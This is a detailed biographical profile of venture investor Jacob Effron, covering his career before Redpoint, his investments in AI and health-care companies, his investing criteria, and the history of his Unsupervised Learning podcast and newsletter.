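# Jacob Effron: his career as a Redpoint investor and host of the Unsupervised Learning podcast

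## Education and work before Redpoint

Jacob Effron is a managing director at Redpoint Ventures, an American venture capital firm, and the host of *Unsupervised Learning*, a podcast of interviews with AI researchers, lab leaders and company founders. People who work in AI tend to know him from the podcast or as an investor in companies such as Abridge, whose software writes up doctors' visits, and Legora, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Raney, Geidt and colleagues (2025) cited both his investing and the podcast in *Announcing Jacob Effron’s Promotion to Managing Director*. Before joining Redpoint, he worked in consulting, at a solar company in Tanzania and at a cancer data company in New York.

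### How venture capital works

Venture capitalists put money into young private companies in exchange for shares. A firm raises most of this money from pension funds, university endowments and similar investors, who commit it to a fund for roughly ten years, and the firm's partners choose the companies. The firm usually charges a yearly fee of about 2% of the fund and keeps about a fifth of any profit. That profit comes only when the firm can sell its shares, normally when a larger company buys the start-up or after the start-up lists on a stock exchange. Most start-ups return little or nothing, so a fund's result depends on a few very large successes. This is why investors will sometimes pay a price that looks absurdly high compared with a company's current sales.

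Companies sell their shares in successive rounds, usually at rising prices. The seed round comes first, often when the company is little more than a founding team. Series A tends to follow once the company has a product and some customers. Series B pays for expansion after the company has found product-market fit, meaning that customers clearly want the product and keep using it. These boundaries are loose, and companies in fashionable fields raise far more at each stage than others.

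Suppose investors value a company at $40 million and put in $10 million. The company is now worth $50 million and they own a fifth of it. If the company later sells a fifth of itself to new investors, the first investors' stake falls from 20% to 16%. But if the new investors value the whole company at $250 million, that 16% is worth $40 million, four times what the first investors paid. This gain is only on paper, because they haven't sold their shares.

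One investor normally leads each funding round, negotiating the price, putting in a large share of the money and often taking a seat on the company's board. Directors vote on major decisions such as hiring or dismissing the chief executive, issuing new shares and selling the company. A board observer attends the same meetings and usually receives the same papers, but has no vote. Observers can still have influence, because founders may listen to advice from someone who cannot outvote them, but their formal power is much smaller than a director's. Draftboard's *Jacob Effron*, a profile on a networking site, lists Effron as a director of Legora and Augment, and as an observer at Abridge, AcuityMD and Garner Health.

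### Redpoint and its two funds

Jeffrey Brody, Tom Dyal, Tim Haley, Brad Jones, John Walecka and Geoff Yang founded Redpoint in 1999, according to Zonebourse, a financial data site. The firm invests from separate early-stage and growth funds. Its early-stage funds concentrate on seed, Series A and Series B rounds, according to *Redpoint Ventures Closes Ninth Early-Stage Fund With $650 Million* (2022), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that has represented Redpoint since it began. Temkin (2025), in *Redpoint raises $650M 3 years after its last big early-stage fund*, reported a tenth early-stage fund, also of $650 million, at a time when many venture firms were raising less. Redpoint raised its fifth growth fund, of $740 million, in 2024, according to the investor database F4 Fund.

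Effron works on the growth side, which Redpoint calls "early growth". In *How Model Progress Shifts the Goalposts*, a 2025 episode of the venture investing podcast The Full Ratchet, he conceded that the name sounds like an oxymoron. Most of the fund's deals are Series B rounds. The fund aims to invest after product-market fit but at the first signs that growth is speeding up, or, in his words, "a half step before something becomes obvious in the numbers." His examples of companies whose rounds the firm has led were the data storage and analysis company Snowflake, the payments company Stripe, and the developer-tool companies Twilio and HashiCorp.

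Series B appears in the descriptions of both funds. The division seems to depend less on the name of the round than on how much evidence the investor has. An early-stage investor may have only a team and a prototype to judge, while an early growth investor can call customers and look at how often they use the product. Redpoint also staffs the two funds separately, and was already referring to an "Early-Growth Team" in 2022.

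### Yale, McKinsey and Tanzania

Effron earned a bachelor's degree in economics and history at Yale. His biography on Redpoint's website, *Jacob Effron*, lists the degree and names McKinsey, Off Grid Electric and Flatiron Health as earlier employers, but gives no dates. The years come from *Jacob Effron* on the profile site me.sh, which is useful for its list of job titles but needs some care. For example, it places his history major at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, rather than at Yale.

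His first job on that list was as a business analyst at McKinsey & Company, a management consulting firm, from 2013 to 2015. Companies and governments pay McKinsey to study problems and recommend what to do. Its business analysts, who mostly join straight from university, do much of the research and modelling. According to another profile, The Org's *Jacob Effron*, he focused on technology, health care and economic development.

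In an interview from around 2024, Effron recalled becoming interested in economic development at McKinsey and doing "a bunch of work in East Africa". The quotation comes from Deciphr AI's *Healthcare's New Era*, a machine-made summary that misspells both McKinsey's name and Effron's, so its wording is only moderately reliable. It is also unclear how much of this work he did as a consultant and how much in his next job, as special projects manager at Off Grid Electric in Tanzania from 2015 to 2016.

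Off Grid Electric sold solar power to households that had no connection to the electricity grid or could not afford one. *This Oxford B-School Solar Startup Is Lighting Up East Africa* (Everitt, 2016) described the company when Effron worked there. Xavier Helgesen and Erica Mackey had met as business students at Oxford, recruited Joshua Pierce as technical head, and moved to Tanzania in 2011 to start it. For $6, the company installed a kit with solar panels, LED lights, a meter and a phone charger. Customers then prepaid for electricity by mobile phone. Off Grid Electric said this cost no more than families were already spending on kerosene, batteries and phone charging. The market was large, since only 15% of Tanzanians had access to electricity in 2012.

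This kind of business needs a lot of capital because the company has to buy and install the equipment at once, then collects its money in small sums over a long period. By early 2016 Off Grid Electric had raised about $108 million, of which $51 million was venture capital and the rest was debt, grants and prizes. Its backers included the American solar company SolarCity and Vulcan Capital, the investment firm of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen. Part of the debt came from IFC, the arm of the World Bank Group that finances private companies, which lent $4.5 million and announced a further $2.5 million from a Canadian fund manager (IFC, 2015).

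The company's progress is harder to establish. When IFC made the loan in February 2015, the company aimed to reach 200,000 Tanzanian households by the end of that year. A year later, Everitt put the number at 10,000 households and an average of 50,000 people each month. If 10,000 households was the total, the company had fallen far short of its target. But the figure may be a monthly rate of new installations, which would fit better with the company's stated plan to reach a million homes by 2017.

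The profiles do not list Effron's projects as "special projects manager", a title that start-ups give to people who move between whatever problems are most pressing. The company's early history shows what sort of place it was to learn in. Its founders first tested demand with off-the-shelf solar equipment, and designed their own only after people had shown that they would pay. They also learned by visiting customers. Helgesen was puzzled to find villagers hanging their brightest lamps on the porch and leaving the house dark, until they explained that the lights were a status symbol and that they spent most evenings outdoors.

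Some accounts of Effron's career refer to Off Grid Electric as Zola Electric because the company changed its name after he left. The old name had proved hard to defend as a trademark, and the new one plays on the Swahili word for solar, according to Trellis, a news site on sustainable business. By July 2018 the company was also working in Rwanda, Ghana and Ivory Coast, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Off Grid Electric rebranded ZOLA Energy, touts latest US$20m debt finance drive* (2018).

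### Flatiron Health

In 2016 Effron moved to Flatiron Health, a New York company that worked with data on cancer patients. He and Redpoint mention this job most, and it is the one closest to his later investing in health care.

Flatiron had two connected businesses. It sold electronic health record software that cancer clinics used to track patients and their treatment, and it turned information from such records into data that researchers could study. The industry uses the term real-world evidence for findings about how treatments perform in ordinary care rather than in a clinical trial, where researchers select the patients and control the treatment. Trials are slow and expensive, and their patients are often healthier than the average person with the disease, so drug companies will pay for good data on patients outside them. Producing that data is difficult because doctors write records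 to treat patients, not for research. Much of the important information is in free text, and somebody has to extract it and put it into a consistent form.

By early 2018 Flatiron was working with more than 265 community cancer clinics, six major academic research centres and 14 of the 15 leading cancer drug companies, according to Roche (2018), the Swiss drug company that was about to buy it.

Effron's first post, from 2016 to 2017, was senior manager of provider business operations. "Provider" is the American term for clinics, hospitals and doctors, so the title indicates that he worked in the part of the company that dealt with cancer clinics. He then worked as a product manager until 2018. Product managers find out what users need, decide what a software team should build next from far more requests than the engineers can handle, and check afterwards whether the feature helped. They rarely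 have authority over the engineers, so they must persuade them.

Asked later what he had taken from the job into investing, Effron began with "a lot of empathy for folks who are Building Products in companies", according to Deciphr AI's transcription. Its summary adds that he learned to identify what customers need and to work out solutions with a team. Many investors with a start-up background would give a similar answer. On The Full Ratchet, he described a more specific habit. He prefers to ask doctors or lawyers whether they love using a product, because an executive in charge of innovation may have bought something that the staff ignore. A product manager would ask the same people the same question, so the habit may come from his time at Flatiron, though Effron did not make that connection himself.

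Effron still uses Flatiron as an example. In 2026, eight years after leaving the company, he discussed its lessons about real-world data, among other subjects, on Neural Compass, a podcast from the health company Jimini, in the episode *Why Healthcare, Ever the Tech Laggard, Finally Got the AI Memo*.

Roche announced on February 15, 2018 that it would buy Flatiron for $1.9 billion, and it completed the purchase on April 6. Some reports give a higher figure, including AlphaStreet's *Swiss giant Roche buys Alphabet-backed Flatiron Health* (2018), which valued the deal at $2.1 billion by adding the 12.6% stake that Roche already held. The two figures are roughly compatible, because if $1.9 billion paid for the remaining 87.4%, the whole company was worth a little under $2.2 billion.

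Roche kept Flatiron as a separate legal entity and promised to preserve its autonomy. It had a commercial reason to do so, since nearly all the leading cancer drug companies were Flatiron's customers and would have been reluctant to depend on a supplier that a competitor controlled.

### Wharton, Maverick Ventures and the move to Redpoint

Effron told The Full Ratchet that after Flatiron was sold, he began to think about what to do with his life. He had long been curious about venture capital and had met investors through his start-up jobs. He then had "the good fortune" of meeting the people at Redpoint, and joined them.

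This account omits Effron's MBA from Wharton, where he was a Palmer Scholar, according to Redpoint. Wharton gives that title to students who graduate in the top 5% of their class, based on their grades over both years of the degree. Between 2008 and 2025, the cut-off ranged from 3.82 to 3.93 out of 4. The award is named after Russell Palmer, a former dean. Poets&Quants (2013), a news site about business schools, compared it to Harvard's Baker Scholar award, which also goes to the top 5%. None of the sources that mention Effron's MBA gives a year for it.

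Redpoint's biography also leaves out Maverick Ventures, where he worked as an investor from 2019 to 2020 according to me.sh. The investment firm Maverick Capital set up Maverick Ventures in 2014 as its early-stage arm. Zonebourse lists the same job and years, but this may not be independent confirmation, because profile sites often draw on the same self-reported career history. Redpoint's omission also weakens the support, though there is no particular reason to doubt that he held the job. Without a date for the MBA, it is unclear whether he worked at Maverick during his studies or after them.

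Effron probably abbreviated his account because he was answering a request for his "backstory" at the start of a podcast. The short version makes the change look more abrupt than it was. The fuller record shows that he had been to business school and had some experience of choosing start-ups before Redpoint hired him.

Effron joined Redpoint in 2020. The Org gives January as his start date and Zonebourse gives January 1, but these are probably default values added to records that had only the year. Zonebourse also lists January 1 as the day he left Maverick. In a conversation after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Effron recalled joining five and a half years earlier, which points to the first months of 2020 but not to a specific month.

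## Investing at Redpoint, 2020 to 2026

Effron told The Full Ratchet that he started at Redpoint as a vice president. In venture capital, a vice president is usually a mid-level investor who finds and researches companies for senior colleagues and ranks below principals, partners and managing directors. Signal, a directory of investors, lists him as a principal but gives no date. He was a partner by July 2024, when Legal IT Insider's *Leya raises $25m Series A two months after announcing $10.5m seed funding* quoted him under that title. No dated announcement of either promotion has turned up. The Org lists him as a partner from January 2020, which contradicts his own account.

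Redpoint announced on May 8, 2025 that it had made Effron a managing director. Raney and colleagues praised his rigour and said that founders sought him out, though such praise is usual when colleagues announce a promotion. Their post also lists 11 investments, which is the best guide to what he had worked on by then.

### Ramp, health care and the first AI companies

Effron's first deal was the Series B of Ramp, which provides corporate cards and software for controlling expenses, according to TBPN Digest's *Redpoint's Jacob Effron on AI's next application wave* (2025), a machine-made summary of an interview that December. The summary gets his surname wrong once, though a first deal is an easy fact to report correctly. Effron said that Ramp set his standard for how fast a team should work. He has kept emphasizing speed since then. When Redpoint invested in the legal company Leya in 2024,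 he praised how quickly it was adding features.

Four other companies on Redpoint's list seem to belong to Effron's early years there, although the sources give no dates for them. Deliverect connects restaurants' own ordering systems with delivery apps. Strive Health cares for people with kidney disease, Garner Health steers employees towards doctors with good results, and AcuityMD sells data and software to medical device companies. Three of the four are in health care, which fits his background at Flatiron. Signal adds Deliverect to the companies where Effron is a board observer, but it marks every job he has had as current, including the one at McKinsey, so he may have given up some of these roles. Redpoint's list also includes Scribe, whose software turns a recorded task into written instructions.

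The next investments were Poolside and Ideogram, both in 2023 according to The Org. Poolside trains AI models to write software, and Ideogram's models generate images. Companies that train their own models need a lot of money for computing before they have much to sell, so they are an unusual fit for a fund that looks for early signs of growth.

### Abridge

Abridge's software records a doctor's conversation with a patient and turns it into a structured note for the medical record. The company announced a $150 million Series C on February 23, 2024. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round and took a board seat, and Redpoint co-led (Abridge, 2024). This fits with Effron's listing as a board observer rather than a director.

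In *Fresh Ink*, Effron and Geidt (2024) explained why Redpoint had invested. They wrote that clinicians were spending two hours on paperwork for every hour of direct care, and that more than 60% of physicians reported symptoms of burnout. Hospital executives worried most about their workforce, so they had a strong reason to buy. The product also linked each sentence of a note to the part of the conversation it came from, so that a doctor could check it, and it worked inside Epic, a records system that many American hospitals use. Effron and Geidt expected the same recordings to help later with billing, treatment decisions and finding patients for clinical trials.

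Redpoint was not especially early to invest in Abridge. The round valued the company at about $850 million, according to Hu's Reuters report, *Healthcare startup Abridge raises $150 million for AI model for clinicians*. Four months earlier, investors had valued it at a little over $200 million. Effron aims to invest half a step before a company's success becomes obvious, but other investors had already noticed Abridge.

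The investment has still done well on paper. According to Fortune (2025), Redpoint invested again in February 2025, in a $250 million round that valued Abridge at $2.75 billion, when about 100 American health systems were using its software. Abridge's last known valuation, from June 2025, is $5.3 billion. By September 2026 it had 678 employees and more than 300 health care organisations as customers, according to 杨 (2026) in *AI初创公司Abridge正在挑战微软Nuance的王者地位*, on the Chinese news site DoNews.

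The same article estimates that Abridge charges about $250 a month for each clinician. If all of the roughly one million practising doctors in the United States subscribed, its revenue would be $3 billion a year. Abridge shares this market with several start-ups and with Microsoft, whose Nuance business sells a competing product, so it has good reason to sell hospitals more than notes. In June 2026 it extended its software to insurance claims and nursing, and Northwestern Medicine began using it across the whole organisation (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Unveils AI-Native Clinician Intelligence Platform with Enterprise-Wide Northwestern Medicine Rollout*).

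### Legora

Legora, formerly Leya, is a Stockholm company whose software helps lawyers research, review and draft documents. As students, its founders experimented with language models on Swedish legal sources. They then developed the product in a conference room at Mannheimer Swartling, a large Nordic law firm. Redpoint led Legora's $25 million Series A in July 2024, and Effron and his colleague Logan Bartlett joined the board, according to the company's *Announcing $25m in Series A* (2024). Of Effron's three best-documented AI investments, Legora is the only one where he has a board vote.

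A Series A is earlier than most of the early growth fund's deals, and Abridge's Series C was later than most. The fund doesn't seem to stick strictly to these labels. According to TBPN Digest, Effron said in the December 2025 interview that a company could now go from seed to Series B in five days.

The table shows Legora's later funding rounds. The figures for 2025 come from Sifted, a news site on European start-ups, and Goodwin (2025), a law firm that advised Legora. Those for 2026 come from Legora's *$550M Series D* (2026) and Bar & Bench's *Legora raises US$550 million from Series E fundraise*.

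| Round | Date | Sum raised | Valuation | Redpoint's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | July 2024 | $25 million | Not given | Led |
| Series B | May 2025 | $80 million | $675 million | Unclear |
| Series C | October 2025 | $150 million | $1.8 billion | Took part |
| Series D | March 2026 | $550 million | $5.55 billion | Took part |
| Series E | October 2026 | $550 million | $8.8 billion | Took part |

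Legora's valuation rose thirteenfold in the 17 months between its Series B and Series E, but the value of an early shareholder's stake rose by less because new shares diluted it. Assuming the valuations include the money raised in each round, the four rounds after the Series A would have cut Redpoint's share of the company by about a third if it had bought no more shares. Redpoint took part in at least three of those rounds, so the actual reduction was probably smaller.

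Dotson (2026), in *Legal AI startup Legora raises $550M at $8.8B*, put Legora's total funding at $866 million, which cannot be right because the last two rounds alone come to $1.1 billion. The published sums, including the $10.5 million seed round, add up to about $1.37 billion.

By October 2026 Legora had more than 1,000 employees, according to *Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides* (Stanciuc, 2026). More than 140,000 legal professionals at over 2,400 law firms and company legal departments were using its software, and its customers included more than half of the 50 highest-grossing American law firms. Its annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of current subscriptions, had passed $200 million. All of these figures come from the company.

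### Physical Intelligence, Sesame and Augment

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, trains AI models that turn camera images and plain-language instructions into robot movements. In November 2024 it raised $400 million at a valuation of about $2.4 billion. Jeff Bezos, Thrive Capital and Lux Capital led the round and Redpoint joined it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Physical Intelligence raises $400M to create a brain* (2024). Redpoint is not on the list of investors that the company gave to CNBC, as published by NBC New York, but Redpoint counts Physical Intelligence among Effron's investments, and he has also called Redpoint an investor. He has no listed board role at the company.

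Physical Intelligence's valuation has risen quickly since then. Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Physical Intelligence Valued at $5.6 Billion* (2025) reported a $600 million round that November, and Bloomberg's *AI Robotics Lab in Talks to Nab $1 Billion* (2026) reported talks in March at a valuation of more than $11 billion. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts the reported valuation at $11.5 billion in a financing earlier in 2026. It says the company was discussing a further round of at least $1 billion in October, at a valuation of about $20 billion, and had not completed it by October 27. Most of these later figures come from press reports and unnamed people, so they are less certain than Legora's.

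Effron is on the board of Augment, which makes an AI assistant for logistics companies. Augment raised an $85 million Series A in September 2025, according to his Signal profile. The profile also links him to the $250 million Series B raised the next month by Sesame, which is developing AI voice companions. The evidence for Sesame is weaker because the company isn't listed on his Redpoint page or in the announcement of his promotion, which came out before that round.

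### What Effron looks for in an application

Abridge, Legora and Augment are vertical AI applications, or AI products built for a single industry. Effron told The Full Ratchet that Redpoint was putting most of its effort into such companies and into large bets, including Physical Intelligence, on consumer products and new kinds of model. He thought the second group might produce a company worth $100 billion, but that it was too early to say how these markets would develop. His tests apply mostly to the vertical applications.

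Effron looks first at a company's wedge, the narrow first product that gets it into its customers' daily work. The wedge should be about ten times better than whatever people used before, and its users should love it. He then asks what the company could build next. Some wedges leave little to add, and Effron thinks these products should be features of somebody else's software. But if every doctor or lawyer opens a tool each day, its maker can keep adding to it for decades. This was already the reasoning behind the Abridge investment, where billing and treatment decisions draw on the same conversation as the note.

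Effron also wants a path to defensibility, meaning protection against competitors copying the product and taking its customers. He doesn't expect a Series A company to have it already. It might come from connecting different groups in an industry, or from using a lead in money and speed to build the broadest product.

Effron said that adapting a model to a particular job takes less data than people expected, so exclusive data had not given companies the unmatched models that many investors once hoped for. He now cares more about whether a company can define good work in its field, test its product against that standard and keep improving the results.

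Legora's experience mostly supports him. In the letter *We just raised another $550 million to bring AI*, Legora's chief executive, Junestrand (2026), says that the company decided in 2023 not to train its own general legal model, partly because it could not afford to. It sends each task to whichever outside model does it best. Junestrand accepts that when every serious competitor uses the same models, the advantage has to come from knowing how a law firm works and earning its lawyers' trust.

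This leaves Legora dependent on suppliers that can also compete with it. Sifted reported that shares in legal software companies fell after Anthropic released a legal tool in early 2026. Legora's valuation still tripled in March, so investors in private companies were evidently less worried.

Effron has also discussed who should run such a company. Nick Moran of New Stack Ventures, who hosts The Full Ratchet, quoted another investor's view that technical founders now start these companies and hire people who know the industry. Effron partly agreed. He said outsiders could now get meetings with the heads of hospitals and law firms that they couldn't have got before, but he thought industry experts had an advantage later, in deciding what to build after the first product succeeded. He has backed both types of founder. Abridge's chief executive is a practising cardiologist, while Legora's founders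 came from the technical side and now employ more than 150 former lawyers to work with customers.

### Developer tools and infrastructure

Companies that sell tools for building AI products face a different danger. A tool may only make up for a weakness in today's models, which the next model may not have. Effron asks whether customers would still need the tool if models became ten times better. They would still have to connect a model to their own data and to the web, for example, and find out why it had failed. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, would also need a way to coordinate when hundreds work at once.

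He told The Full Ratchet that the tool must also meet a need customers have today. A company that builds for a need it expects in two years has no customers to learn from until then. Since methods change every few months, much of the bet is on how quickly the team can respond. These tests are hard to apply. Effron admitted that few companies had put agents to work, so nobody knew exactly what form the lasting needs would take.

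Effron has invested less in infrastructure, the software and services on which others build, than these views might suggest. Redpoint lists his fields as AI, enterprise software and healthcare. None of the companies described above mainly sells tools for building AI products, though Poolside comes close because its models are for software developers. By December 2025 he was more optimistic about infrastructure companies because, according to TBPN Digest, he thought models had become stable enough for them to build on.

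Redpoint as a whole covers a wider range of areas than Effron does. He joined his colleagues Scott Raney, Alex Bard and Patrick Chase for a panel at the firm's annual meeting with its investors. Redpoint released the discussion as episode 61 of his podcast, Unsupervised Learning, under the title *Redpoint’s AI Investors Break Down What Separates Enduring AI Companies*. According to the published timings, the panel spent less than two minutes on infrastructure and about ten on applications. It then discussed founders, competition with established companies, why AI start-ups fail and how to deal with high valuations.

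### Why medicine and law

Effron likes investing in medicine and law partly because quality matters so much in them. He told The Full Ratchet that nobody wants to go to a hospital whose AI is half as good at a tenth of the cost, and that venture firms do not want lawyers who use a mediocre tool because it is cheap. A company with the best product should be able to charge for it in such markets, whereas a cheaper competitor can take customers who will accept something 60% or 70% as good.

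Moran countered that companies might adopt AI faster for low-stakes work because mistakes there do little harm. Effron thought there was a good argument for this and gave customer support as a possible example. But he worried that companies would then look for the lowest price, since the easiest tasks to automate are often ones they had already outsourced or never cared much about. He thinks a start-up can begin by answering routine questions but has to move on to more valuable work.

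Junestrand similarly writes that Legora does not cut prices to win deals. A chief executive who has just raised money has every reason to say this, but the company's growth makes it believable. The weaker part of Effron's argument is its comparison of a good tool with a bad one. If several companies build equally good tools on the same models, hospitals and law firms can care about quality and still choose the cheapest. Medicine and law would then protect companies from price competition less than he suggests.

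### How fast is fast enough?

Investors in business software long used a rule of thumb known as "triple twice, double three times". Under this rule, a company that starts with $2 million in ARR would reach $6 million after one year, $18 million after two, $36 million after three, $72 million after four and $144 million after five. Moran asked Effron about another investor's claim that the rule was dead and that the new goal was $100 million in less than three years.

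Effron said that companies that follow the old rule are still very good businesses, and joked that anyone who had one should send it to him. But growth at that rate no longer shows that an AI company has found the strongest demand an investor could hope for, because some AI products grow so much faster. Legora says that it went from $1 million to $100 million in under 18 months and added the next $100 million in under six. An investor looking at a slower AI company now needs another reason to expect success. For example, its industry may be adopting AI later, or its product may work much better once models improve.

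Moran was also worried about the fast-growing companies. He had seen customers rush to buy simple products built on other companies' models, and then seen the businesses collapse. He contrasted Wiz, a security company that grew quickly and kept its customers, with Cameo, which sells personal video messages from celebrities and whose growth declined. He said it is risky to invest large sums in a company without a record of keeping its customers.

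Effron replied that waiting for that record means paying more, because after two or three years of fast growth and loyal customers, everybody can see how good the company is. He said the job is to find earlier signs by talking to as many people as possible and working out which demand will last. This fairly describes how his fund is supposed to make money, but it doesn't show that he can do this reliably. Even Legora is not yet proof that he can. It had a little over 400 customers in late 2025, according to Goodwin, and more than 2,400 a year later, so if they sign yearly contracts, most have not yet had to decide whether to renew.

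## The podcast and newsletter, 2023 to 2026

Effron's first podcast was *Vital Signs*, a Redpoint show about health care that he launched on July 5, 2022, about two years after joining the firm. His first guest was Adam Boehler, who had run the federal office that tests new ways for the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid to pay for care. Effron hosted the first seven episodes alone, according to the show's feed. Nikhil Krishnan came on as a guest that September and was co-hosting by October 11. Krishnan founded Out of Pocket, which tries to bring more people into health care and help them start companies there.

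Many of the early guests had run large public programmes or insurers. Seema Verma talked about running the Medicare and Medicaid agency during the pandemic, and Sarah London talked about leading Centene, which covers 15 million people on Medicaid. In February 2024 Effron interviewed Amy Abernethy, a former chief medical officer of Flatiron, about real-world evidence, which he had worked on there.

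AI came up more and more often, and Redpoint began releasing some interviews on both of Effron's shows. His June 2023 conversation with Daphne Koller, who runs the drug discovery company Insitro, was the 24th episode of *Vital Signs* and the 10th of *Unsupervised Learning*. *Vital Signs* slowed after that. It had 49 episodes by September 2024 and took another 20 months to reach its 68th, on May 29, 2026.

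### The launch of Unsupervised Learning

On February 16, 2023, eleven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Patrick Chase and Effron posted a "Coming soon" notice for their newsletter on Substack. Redpoint released a two-minute trailer for the podcast the same day. Both were named Unsupervised Learning, after the technical term for training a model on unlabelled data.

The first episode came out on February 22. Effron and Jason Warner, then a partner at Redpoint, interviewed Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. They discussed whether companies should keep their models closed, and Delangue compared the largest closed models to Formula One cars, according to Unsupervised Learning's *Hugging Face CEO Clem Delangue on The Future of Open vs Closed*. In the next episode, released on March 7, Effron and Chase interviewed Matei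 Zaharia, a co-founder of the data company Databricks. The Unsupervised Learning newsletter covered the two interviews in posts on March 6 and March 20.

### What ten companies had learned

The newsletter's first essay, *Using New Language Models Effectively* (Effron and Chase, 2023), appeared on February 27, though Redpoint's website dates it March 1. It drew on conversations with people at ten companies that had already released features built on large language models. The companies included GitHub, the design company Canva, the audio and video editor Descript, and the search engine Neeva.

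Effron and Chase found that companies could start small. Six people, not counting those at OpenAI who trained the underlying model, had shipped the first version of GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type. Within a year, 1.2 million engineers had used it. A company could pay to use another firm's model, adapt an open one, or train its own. Paying for another firm's model was the easiest way to find out whether an idea worked.

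Much of their advice was about working with models that made mistakes. Descript let users retype a passage if the generated speech was wrong. Canva found that people wanted suggestions rather than finished work, and it spent as long on safety measures as on building the feature. Ada, which automates customer support, first used a language model to answer general questions from visitors who had not logged in, where an error would do little harm. Two years later, on The Full Ratchet, Effron was still giving start-ups similar advice about where to begin.

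Other lessons were more technical. A model has no information about a customer's private files, so it cannot act on a request such as "send an email to John". The note-taking company Mem addressed this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Software can compare these lists to find the notes most relevant to a request, including those that explain who John is, and pass them to the model. Neeva similarly used a relevance score, and if it found no good page for a query, it gave no answer rather than let the model invent one.

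Neeva also wanted answers to start appearing in under 1.5 seconds, and the largest models were too slow. It had OpenAI's most powerful model summarise many web pages, then used the summaries to train its own smaller, faster model.

Effron and Chase admitted that nobody had worked out what to charge. Each request to a model cost the company money, but most customers paid a fixed subscription, so the heaviest users could be the least profitable.

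The essay was early and practical, with examples specific enough to be useful. But Effron and Chase chose companies that had already released something and relied on what those companies' staff told them, so a company that had tried the same methods and given up would not have appeared. The essay was also a source of podcast guests. Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI and Beyang Liu of the coding company Sourcegraph, both quoted in it, came on the show in 2024.

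### The newsletter goes quiet

Chase and Effron wrote another essay in June 2023, on Databricks' purchase of the AI company Mosaic and the falling cost of training and running models. The next essay, *Eight Key Lessons for Rocket-Shipping AI Products* (Effron, Chase and Segall, 2024, with Crystal Liu), collected advice from podcast guests at companies such as Adobe for businesses that were moving from experiments to finished products. *Insights on AI Product Success*, a short summary in the newsletter Venture watch, lists four of the lessons: bring different kinds of specialist together, invest in good data, improve the product in small steps, and use open-source tools. As summarized there, the lessons are much more general than the previous year's advice.

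On August 21, 2024, Effron and Tony Shi published the AI Builder Survey, which followed up the podcast's conversations about using generative AI. In November 2025 it was still the latest of the newsletter's 12 posts. Reletter's newsletter directory entry, *Unsupervised Learning*, still listed 12 posts in June 2026, so posting had probably not resumed. The directory also describes the newsletter as weekly, which it never was.

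Seven of the 12 posts accompanied podcast episodes. Redpoint's episode notes have since grown from a sentence or two to several paragraphs, and may have partly replaced the newsletter.

### From four hosts to one name

*Unsupervised Learning* started with four co-hosts from Redpoint: Effron; Warner, formerly GitHub's chief technology officer; Erica Brescia, formerly GitHub's chief operating officer; and Chase, a former machine learning engineer at LinkedIn. Jordan Segall, another Redpoint investor, joined the list of co-hosts in July 2023. Warner had left it by September 12 and went on to run Poolside, a coding model company that Redpoint invested in that year.

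The hosts never shared the show equally. According to the episode notes for Redpoint's *Unsupervised Learning with Jacob Effron*, Effron took part in 12 of the first 13 interviews, sometimes alone. But a November 2024 copy of the show's description presented Effron, Chase, Segall and Brescia as equal partners, and Redpoint still called them co-hosts in April 2025.

Effron's name was probably added to the podcast's title in the second half of 2025, since a Swedish podcast directory still listed the old title in July. Redpoint also changed the description to have Effron hosting "alongside" the other three. By mid-May 2026, the credits in each new episode's notes named only him. His colleagues still join him when a guest is connected to their own work. Chase, for example, joined an October 2026 interview with Modal, a computing company in which he had led an investment.

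### The guests

In the first two years, most guests ran companies that sold AI products or the tools for building them. Guests included the heads of Jasper, Perplexity, LangChain and Runway, and managers at Adobe, Notion and Salesforce who were adding AI to established software. Researchers also appeared throughout. The third guest was Illia Polosukhin, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

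Effron's colleague Logan Bartlett interviewed two of the biggest names on the *Unsupervised Learning* feed in those years: Dario Amodei of Anthropic in 2023 and Sam Altman of OpenAI in 2024. He did both interviews for a separate Redpoint podcast, and *Unsupervised Learning* carried them too.

Senior researchers became much more common as guests from late 2024. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, appeared that December, and Noam Shazeer of Google, another of the transformer paper's authors, followed early in 2025. In the spring of 2026 Effron interviewed OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and then Yann LeCun and Oriol Vinyals a week apart.

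LeCun and Vinyals made a good pair because they disagree deeply. LeCun, who had left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence because they cannot predict the consequences of their actions. He expected the industry to recognise this by early 2027, according to Redpoint's notes. He also explained why his new company had taken no money from Silicon Valley venture firms. Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, thought that general intelligence might in some sense already be here. He was more interested in practical problems such as memory, where he favoured letting a model look things up in stored files over building every new fact into the model.

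Redpoint has not explained the change in guests. A better-known show can attract better-known people, and by then a new model could ruin or rescue the kind of company Effron invests in, so he had good reason to interview the people who made the models. He still invited founders and executives. Four of the five episodes between September and early November 2026 were about companies that sell models, training or computing power.

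### The format

Most episodes are interviews of 45 minutes to an hour, though LeCun's ran to 82 minutes. Effron usually begins with the guest's latest product or research, then moves on to competitors and to what the technology still can't do. He ends with a set of short questions, labelled "rapid fire" in the 2023 notes and "quickfire" now. For years he routinely asked what the guest thought was overhyped and underhyped in AI. He also asked what had surprised guests most in building their company and which start-ups excited them.

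From late 2023 to mid-2024, the hosts often stayed on after the guest left to discuss the interview. A newer feature is the "AI Vibe Check", in which Effron discusses recent news with Ari Morcos, who runs the data company Datology AI, and Rob Toews, an investor at Radical Ventures. Because Morcos and Toews keep returning, listeners can check their forecasts. In December 2025, Morcos said it was more likely than not that a Chinese open model would be the best in the world at some point in 2026. Six months later, the three discussed whether open models near the frontier were disappearing as Meta and the Chinese labs pulled back.

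Redpoint has released about two numbered episodes a month since the start and reached number 97 on November 5, 2026. The full feed, which includes bonus episodes and the trailer, had 106 entries by then. No reliable audience figure was found. The show averaged 4.9 stars on Apple Podcasts in June 2026, but from only 51 ratings, and few listeners leave one.

### Why an investor makes a podcast

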